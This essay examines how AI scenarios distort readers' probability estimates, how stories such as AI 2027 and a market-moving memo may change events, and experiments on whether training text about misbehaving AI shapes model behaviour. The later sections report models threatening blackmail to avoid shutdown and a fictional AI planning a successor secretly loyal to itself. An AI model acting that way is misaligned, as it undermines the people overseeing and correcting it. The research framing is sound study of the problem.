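Suppose someone judges the chance of a national power cut next year. The description "a power cut" has a support of 3 and "no power cut" has 7, so she says 30 percent. Someone else is asked about the same event, described as "a power cut caused by a storm, an equipment failure, a cyberattack or anything else". Naming the causes raises the support to 5, so he says 5 / (5 + 7), or about 42 percent. Three other people each judge one cause against "any other outcome", which has a support of 8 each time. Storms and equipment failures each have a support of 2, and cyberattacks have 1. The three answers are 20, 20 and 11 percent, which add up to 51 percent. These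 numbers are invented, but they show how the estimates for three parts of an event can add up to more than the estimate for the whole event.

Doctors make the same error. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, told 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man in hospital with a heart attack. Each physician judged one of four outcomes, chosen at random:

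- he would die in hospital (14 percent on average);
- he would leave hospital but die within a year (26 percent);
- he would live for between one and ten years (55 percent);
- he would live for more than ten years (69 percent).

Separate groups each judged the chance of a different outcome for the same patient. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent. Each group also overestimated its own outcome compared with published survival figures. The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Among 149 medical students in Toronto, half judged the chance that the patient would survive his stay in hospital and half the chance that he would die there. Their average estimates were 78 and 21 percent, which add up to 99 percent.

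In the same set of studies, 59 junior doctors at Stanford considered a young woman with abdominal pain. Some saw a list of two possible diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" a probability of 50 percent. Others saw a list with three more diagnoses. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent, although together these covered the same illnesses as "none of the above" on the short list. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one. The doctors with the short list had either overlooked some illnesses or not taken them seriously enough.

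Lists can affect decisions too. Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient with fever and headache to 148 medical students and said that many diagnoses were possible. Twenty percent of students recommended a brain scan when the description mentioned only sinusitis, compared with 32 percent when it also mentioned four more serious conditions. A ministry that reads a list of AI disasters might similarly be more willing to pay for safeguards, even if nobody has shown that any of the disasters is likely.

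The effect also appears outside medicine. According to *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003), experienced auditors at large accounting firms judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when the researchers divided it into four that together were equivalent to it. Redelmeier and colleagues point out that the effect also appeared when people knew that chance had determined which possibility they were judging. This suggests that it doesn't arise only because people take a question about, say, a cyberattack as a hint that one is likely.

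When people judge the probability of each possibility separately, their estimates sometimes add up to too little. In 1999 Laura Macchi and two colleagues asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than petrol, and asked others how likely it was that petrol freezes at a lower temperature than alcohol. The average answers added up to less than 100 percent. People who know almost nothing about a subject may find every specific claim about it hard to believe. This may apply to AI, since many people know very little about it.

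### What scenarios did to Tetlock's experts

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes testing scenario exercises on political experts. He had them imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its disintegration, and for the Japanese economy. According to the economist Bryan Caplan's account on Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. The exercise made every outcome seem more likely, and afterwards the average expert's probabilities for Canada's possible futures added up to 158 percent.

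Tetlock is better known for dividing experts into hedgehogs, who explain everything with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many sources and, according to Cato Unbound, are comfortable with uncertainty. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenario exercises most distorted the judgements of foxes who specialised in the country they were judging. A hedgehog who thought Canada would obviously survive dismissed the strange scenarios. The foxes took each one seriously, and the specialists among them probably knew enough to fill in the details. People who read AI scenarios closely also tend to be open-minded specialists, so the scenarios may mislead them more than the sceptics they argue with.

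Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found something similar in judgements about the past. Experts with strong theories were more likely to reject the idea that history could easily have gone another way. Other experts could surprise themselves by working through what might have happened, but the more effort they put in, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many alternatives.

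The total of 158 percent is certainly a mistake, regardless of what happened to Canada. Caplan also reports that the exercise raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, and concludes that it made them less accurate. This is weaker evidence, because Canada is only one case and the outcome was close. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so an expert who thought Canada might well break up was not obviously wrong about the odds.

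Paul Schoemaker, who studies decisions and has worked on scenarios with companies, came to a more favourable conclusion in 1993. He looked at a different error, overconfidence. When people are asked for a range that they are 90 percent sure contains some future price, they usually make it too narrow, so the true price falls outside it much more than a tenth of the time. Schoemaker found that working through several scenarios led people to widen their ranges. He suggested that one bias was correcting another, because a good story makes a remote outcome seem more likely and overconfident people give remote outcomes too little weight.

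Schoemaker's and Tetlock's results are compatible, because the effect of scenarios depends on how overconfident people are beforehand. If a manager is sure that oil will cost between $60 and $80 a barrel next year, a story about a war and another about a glut may persuade her to widen her range to $45 to $110, which is probably an improvement. Tetlock's experts began with probabilities that added up correctly, and after similar exercises they no longer did. Ranges can also become too wide to be of much use, as when a forecaster's 90 percent ranges always contain the answer. And scenarios don't always reduce confidence. The transport experts studied by Phadnis and colleagues were just as confident on average after seeing several scenarios as before.

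The contrast between scenarios was essential in Schoemaker's case. Someone who expects superhuman AI between 2040 and 2060 might widen her range in both directions after reading a fast story and a slow one. If she reads only AI 2027, she may just shift the whole range earlier.

### False facts that readers keep

A scenario can also distort a reader's estimates by giving her false facts to base them on. In *Learning facts from fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories containing true and false claims about the world. A false claim might be that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. On a later quiz, true claims in the stories led to more right answers and false claims led to more wrong ones. People often knew that the story had helped them, but also tended to think they had known the answer before reading it.

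Appel and Richter's kidnapping story, discussed in the previous section, changed how strongly people agreed with a claim. Marsh and her colleagues showed that people also use what they read in stories to answer factual questions, and may not realise that a story was the source. For example, a reader who gets the idea that AI labs have poor security from a novel may think she has always known it, and so won't ask where she read it.

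Warnings do not help much. In 2006 Marsh and Lisa Fazio told some readers that the stories contained errors, and these readers relied on the errors as much as unwarned readers did. Making the stories easier to read didn't help either, though it should have left people more attention for spotting mistakes. Readers absorbed fewer errors when they had to press a key each time they noticed one, but they still absorbed some.

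A general note that AI 2027 is not a plain prediction, like the one its authors added to the main page, may therefore do little to stop readers absorbing its details. The comparison with quiz questions is imperfect, though. A careful reader can catch a wrong capital city because she may already know the right one, but she can't check an event set next year against what she knows, so the writer would have to point out that it is invented.

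### What carries over to stories about AI

None of these experiments used a story about AI catastrophe. Redelmeier and colleagues could show that their physicians' answers about heart attacks were too high by comparing them with published survival rates, but nobody has such a figure for AI takeovers. Researchers could still test for inconsistency by asking one group how likely a takeover is that follows a Chinese theft and ends with a bioweapon, and another group how likely a takeover is by any route. If the first group gave a higher figure, at least one group would be wrong. But the result wouldn't show whether the story had made the first group too worried or the second group wasn't worried enough.

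Readers can put the probability of AI catastrophe too low or too high. Like the Stanford doctors with the short list, someone who has never read an AI scenario may give too little probability to disasters she hasn't thought of, and a story that describes one may improve her estimate. But a book that describes ten ways AI could end civilisation, and has one sentence about everything turning out fine, unpacks only the catastrophe. According to support theory, that alone is enough to raise the reader's estimate of catastrophe.

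Readers also need to correct differently for a detailed story and a list of disasters. A reader who becomes more convinced with each added step in a story has made the conjunction error, unless she also learned something from the steps. When a writer adds another route to the same outcome, the reader should raise her estimate only if she had not already allowed for that route. Marcus's eight conditions made AI 2027 look almost impossible, whereas an advocate who asks for the probability of eight separate disasters one at a time will probably get a very large total.

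### Remedies with some evidence behind them

Asking for the probability of the outcome before asking about the story is a common suggestion, but it is less effective by itself than it sounds. The students in the heart-attack experiment had already estimated how common heart attacks were, and 65 percent still gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack. They did much better when they also estimated the number of men over 55 and worked with whole numbers. A reader of AI 2027 could therefore imagine 100 possible futures and write down how many include a theft of the best American model, how many include an AI takeover, and how many include both. If the last number is higher than either of the others, her estimates are inconsistent.

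She should still record her estimate before she reads. Tetlock's experts gave consistent estimates before their exercise, and without those earlier figures nobody would have known how much the exercise had changed their judgements. After reading, she can estimate the chance of a takeover by any route and the chance of no takeover, since the medical students' answers to a two-way question added up to almost exactly 100 percent. If she prefers to judge several outcomes separately, she can add up her estimates and scale them all in proportion so that they total 100 percent. If they first add up to 158 percent, for example, an outcome she rated at 40 percent should come down to about 25 percent. Her estimates will then be consistent, but an outcome she imagined in more detail than the rest will still have too large a share.

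To correct for the effect of vivid detail, a reader needs to imagine the alternatives as well. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that people who explained a second outcome were less biased towards the first. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first, but it did have to be plausible, so an unconvincing happy ending won't correct for a convincing catastrophe. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly advise doctors to compare equally specific possibilities, instead of comparing one named disease with everything else. Someone who has read a detailed story about an AI takeover should therefore read equally detailed accounts of a decade of slow AI progress and of a failed takeover attempt before estimating how likely any of them is.

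Writers can help by marking invented details where they occur. In Marsh and Fazio's experiments, only the readers who pressed a key at each error became less suggestible, which suggests that a reminder works best at the moment of reading. In an online scenario, the writer could colour each sentence according to whether it describes something that has happened, extends a measured trend or was invented for the plot.

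## Do the stories change the events they describe?

It is harder to estimate how likely a scenario is if publishing it changes the odds. Investors, officials and AI companies read stories about AI, and some of them act on what they read. The stories also end up in the text that companies use to train new models.

A story can prevent the events it describes or help to cause them:

- **Self-defeating:** a writer describes an AI that escapes through a security flaw → companies read the story and fix the flaw → no AI escapes → the story looks like a failed forecast.
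- **Self-fulfilling:** a writer describes an arms race between two countries → each government expects the other to race → both speed up → the story looks like a good forecast.

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. His example was a sound bank that collapses because a false rumour leads its customers to withdraw their money. Warnings about the year 2000 computer bug may have had the opposite effect and prevented what they predicted. Programmers warned that old software would mistake 2000 for 1900, companies and governments spent enormous sums fixing it, and very little went wrong. People still disagree about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was small.

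A story that can change the events it describes is harder to judge by any standard. If no AI has taken over by 2031, someone grading AI 2027 won't know whether it was wrong or whether it persuaded people to prevent a takeover. A campaigner who frightens governments may push them into a race to build AI. An official who prepares for a hostile rival may provoke a rival into becoming hostile. A plot that critics found unrealistic may become realistic because people copied it.

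Accuracy and usefulness can also conflict. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40 percent if nobody worries about it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough precautions to cut the chance by three quarters of a point. A forecaster who publishes 40 percent brings the chance down to 10. For her forecast to stay true after people read it, she has to solve p = 40 − 0.75p, which gives about 23 percent. Publishing that figure makes her accurate, but it leaves the chance of a takeover more than twice as high as publishing 40 percent would. She can avoid the conflict by giving two conditional forecasts, 40 percent if governments do nothing and 10 percent if they take certain precautions. But only one of the conditions will be met, so nobody can check the other forecast.

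### A memo from 2028

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", by James van Geelen and Alap Shah. It is written as a memo dated June 2028, headed *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, and describes two years in which AI met every expectation and the economy collapsed. In this scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and American shares have fallen 38 percent from their peak.

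In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI. The workers then spend less, so firms that sell to them lose sales and cut more jobs to protect their profits. In one example, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs still fall from $105 million to $90 million, which is why weak demand doesn't slow the purchase of AI.

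The preface calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction". But the memo names real companies, including Mastercard, American Express and DoorDash, and contains invented Bloomberg headlines with future dates.

The next day the Dow Jones fell more than 800 points, or 1.66 percent, and software shares did especially badly, according to Fortune (2026). Oninvest reported that every share mentioned in the memo fell several percent. The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, compared the episode to Orson Welles's 1938 radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which he says made thousands of Americans panic. Some historians now think newspapers greatly exaggerated that panic, which is also a reason to check how much the memo really affected the market.

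The timing suggests that the memo had some effect, but nobody has measured how much. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said only that the dip "may have been" partly caused by a work of fiction, and noted that fears about AI had set off several sell-offs in the previous year. The fall in the shares the memo named is better evidence of its effect than the fall in the index. But the memo also names companies that prosper in its story, such as Nvidia. If their shares fell too, investors may have been reacting to general gloom about AI and not to the memo's argument. A stronger test would compare the named companies with similar ones that the memo left out.

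A fall of this size doesn't require many people to believe the story. If investors had raised their estimate of the probability of a 38 percent crash by just over four percentage points, that would justify a drop of about 1.66 percent. A trader may also think the memo is nonsense and sell because she expects others to sell. Labelling the memo as a scenario doesn't remove that reason to sell, and Green and Brock's experiments suggest that the label has little effect on readers who are absorbed in the story.

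Economists were mostly unimpressed. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a large trading firm's rebuttal, which blamed the alarm on ignorance of basic macroeconomics. *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'* (Cingari, 2026) gives the main objection, that productivity booms have historically led to growth. Money that a company saves on wages goes to someone, such as its owners, its suppliers or customers who pay lower prices. The memo describes "Ghost GDP", output that never circulates through the economy, and points out that machines buy nothing for pleasure, but the machines' owners spend money on pleasure or invest it. The critics' argument is less reassuring about the short run, because laid-off workers could default on their mortgages long before new demand creates new jobs.

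The memo could be wrong about economics and still help to bring about some of what it describes. If it lowers share prices, boards come under pressure and demand cuts, and the layoffs then seem to confirm the story. Four days after the memo appeared, Jack Dorsey announced that his payments company, Block, would cut its staff by 40 percent, saying that AI tools had changed how to run a company. Fortune reported that Block's shares rose by nearly 14 percent the next day. Dorsey had probably planned such a large cut before the memo appeared, so the memo is unlikely to have caused it. But the rise in Block's share price gave other executives a reason to make similar cuts.

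### What AI 2027 did in Washington

Vice President JD Vance is the best-known official to have read AI 2027. He said so in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, published in May 2025, the month after the scenario came out. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

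This shows that the scenario reached the top of the American government, but not that it changed a decision. Vance had already played down AI safety in his Paris speech that February, before AI 2027 came out. Like Reagan after *The Day After*, he may have interpreted the story to fit what he already thought.

Lifland told AXRP that the response to AI 2027 was larger than he had expected, at roughly the 90th percentile of his predictions. Most of the attention was positive, and some people who disagreed with the scenario still thought it worth reading. He believes that many readers came to take fast progress more seriously, as the team wanted. He also thinks that people who enter AI safety because of AI 2027 understand the danger more clearly than other newcomers. But he was disappointed that so few people did good work that built on the scenario. His account describes attention and beliefs,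 and as a member of the team he is not a neutral judge of either.

Some people in AI safety worry that stories about a race with China encourage one, and have suggested that Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which argued that the United States must stay ahead, had this effect. For example, suppose each government would pause if it thought the other was at least 60 percent likely to pause too. Both start at 70 percent, so both would pause. If a vivid story about theft and betrayal lowers their estimates to 50 percent, both race, although each would have preferred that neither did.

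The AI 2027 team says it wasn't recommending anything, and everybody dies in the scenario's race ending. The team thought a scenario without the race would have been unrealistic. In Lifland's summary of the plot, a country that won't put AIs in charge of its industry expects to lose to one that will. *Introducing Plan A* explains that in the group's later scenario, AI 2040, the president proposes joint regulation to China because he can't control AI while the race continues.

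This is a good answer to the charge that the authors want a race, but a weaker one to the charge that they encourage it. The lesson that racing kills everyone will persuade only readers who believe the AI will be misaligned. A reader who finds the Chinese theft convincing and the scheming AI far-fetched will conclude that America should guard its models and go faster. Even the slowdown ending could support that view, because the American committee ends up with a loyal superintelligence and great power.

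### What models may learn from stories about AI

Officials were also the intended audience for one of the best-known experiments on AI behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model worked for an invented company and learned from emails that an engineer was having an affair and was about to shut it down. Models from several developers threatened to reveal the affair. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later said the point was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when talking to policymakers (quoted in Willison, 2026).

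The test was a piece of fiction, and the models may have learned how to respond to it from other fiction. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict a huge collection of text. This includes stories about HAL and the Terminator, and researchers' essays on how an AI might deceive people. When a developer later tells the model that it is an AI assistant, the model may predict what such a character would do next and act that way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has warned about it, called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

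*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test. The team trained four versions of a small model that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team replaced about 9 percent of the text to remove almost everything about AI. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, that made up about 1 percent of the total. The invented documents showed AIs misbehaving for the third model and behaving well for the fourth.

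The team then asked the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. One question came from the passage of AI 2027 in which Agent-4 plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose between building a successor that shared the developers' goals and one that secretly shared the model's own. The table shows how often each version chose the bad answer.

| What the model read about AI | Questions that the invented documents covered | Other questions, from a textbook |
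|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Almost nothing | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to make models somewhat worse, since the second model did better than the first. But the filter removed neutral and favourable discussion as well as fiction about hostile AI, so the result doesn't show that the fiction is the cause. Adding more bad examples made surprisingly little difference. The third model was trained on about 5.5 billion extra tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 40,000 long novels. It gave the bad answer six percentage points more often on the questions those documents covered, and no more often on the others.

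All four models then went through the same training to become assistants. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first model still gave the bad answer 34 percent of the time and the fourth 9 percent. The third, which had been pretrained on text about misbehaving AIs, did better than the first. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model's pretraining data contains many examples of it. In other runs, they added the documents about misbehaving AIs only near the end of pretraining, and some of the harm remained after the assistant training.

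Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting, and these models were too weak for a realistic test. The team also had the resources for only one run of each version, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a stronger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training. On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In realistic conversations, the first two copies mostly did about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, their average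 scores did not differ significantly. The researchers guess that both sets of documents simply made the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. They also warn that the documents may have been too few, or of the wrong kind.

Anthropic has made the strongest public claim. It wrote on X that the original source of Claude's blackmail attempts was internet text that "portrays AI as evil", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*. Its researchers are more careful in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), where they say the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction. They think its safety training, mostly ordinary chats, didn't prepare it to act on its own, so it treated the test as the start of a dramatic story. In a related test, the model misbehaved much more when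 the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

The team then trained models on new stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them about blackmail. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that these stories, together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Models trained on the documents also continued to behave better than models without that training throughout later reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

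These results show that good stories can help. They don't show that bad stories caused the problem, because a remedy can work without reversing the cause. The model could also have learned blackmail from thrillers about people. To test whether hostile stories were the cause, Anthropic would have to remove them and train the model again, as Tice and colleagues did on a small scale. Training on conversations in which Claude advised users facing ethical dilemmas was more efficient than training on stories. A much smaller set of these conversations cut misbehaviour on a group of similar tests from 22 to about 1 percent.

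Other experiments support the broader idea that the documents a model is trained on affect how it interprets later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave both the same training in how to behave. The models ended up with different values. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to cheat on tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. Ordinary safety training corrected the misbehavior in chats but not when the models worked as agents. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the misbehavior disappeared when the researchers used documents that separated cheating from being bad.

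Whether later training removes the effect therefore depends on the training and the test. The OpenAI result, which came from the heaviest reasoning training, gives the most reason to think that hostile stories do little lasting harm and kind ones little lasting good. Anthropic has raised the possibility that longer training after the first stage will make models less like characters in their training data. If so, fiction will have less effect, good or bad, on future models.

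### What writers can do, and what it costs

Labels are easy to add, but the Citrini memo shows that they may have little effect. Writers worried about affecting markets could invent their companies, as AI 2027 does with OpenBrain, and leave out fake headlines from real news services. This would make the story less forceful, and readers couldn't check its claims about a particular firm. An investment firm could also disclose whether it stands to gain if the shares it names fall. It would give up some privacy, but readers could better judge its motives.

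For officials, the best remedy is probably an ending in which people prevent the disaster, because it gives frightened readers an alternative to racing. The ending has to be believable, and the AI 2027 team couldn't write a convincing one that didn't depend on luck. But a very convincing ending may persuade readers that somebody will deal with the problem. The writer can reduce both risks by stating what the good ending depends on, such as inspectors who can find hidden chips, though this slows the story.

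Writers can also try to keep their work out of training data by blocking the programs that collect text, or by marking the page with a request that developers exclude it. This works only if developers cooperate, and it doesn't cover reviews and summaries on other sites. It may also hide the work from people who search with AI. The AI 2027 team has argued against such self-censorship. It says that one more story adds very little to the training data, and that if the danger proves real, developers should filter their data instead of asking everybody to stop discussing AI. The experiment by Tice and colleagues used 40,000 novels' worth of bad examples, which supports the first point, but a famous scenario also inspires thousands of articles and imitations.

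Filtering also has drawbacks for developers. A model that has never read about deceptive AI may be less useful to researchers studying it, and in the same experiment, removing text helped much less than adding good examples. The case is stronger for removing technical details that a misaligned AI could use to avoid detection, such as how developers monitor a model's reasoning. A novelist can usually leave these out without damaging the plot.

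A story that is good for officials to read may not be good for models to train on. In many of the helpful documents, an AI considers doing something harmful and decides against it. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, the committee makes the crucial decision, and Agent-4 never changes its mind. A writer who changed this to help future models would be telling human readers that a dangerous AI may restrain itself, which could make them less careful. The writer doesn't need to make that change, because developers can produce the stories their models need. Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents for their experiment, and Anthropic also had a model write its stories.
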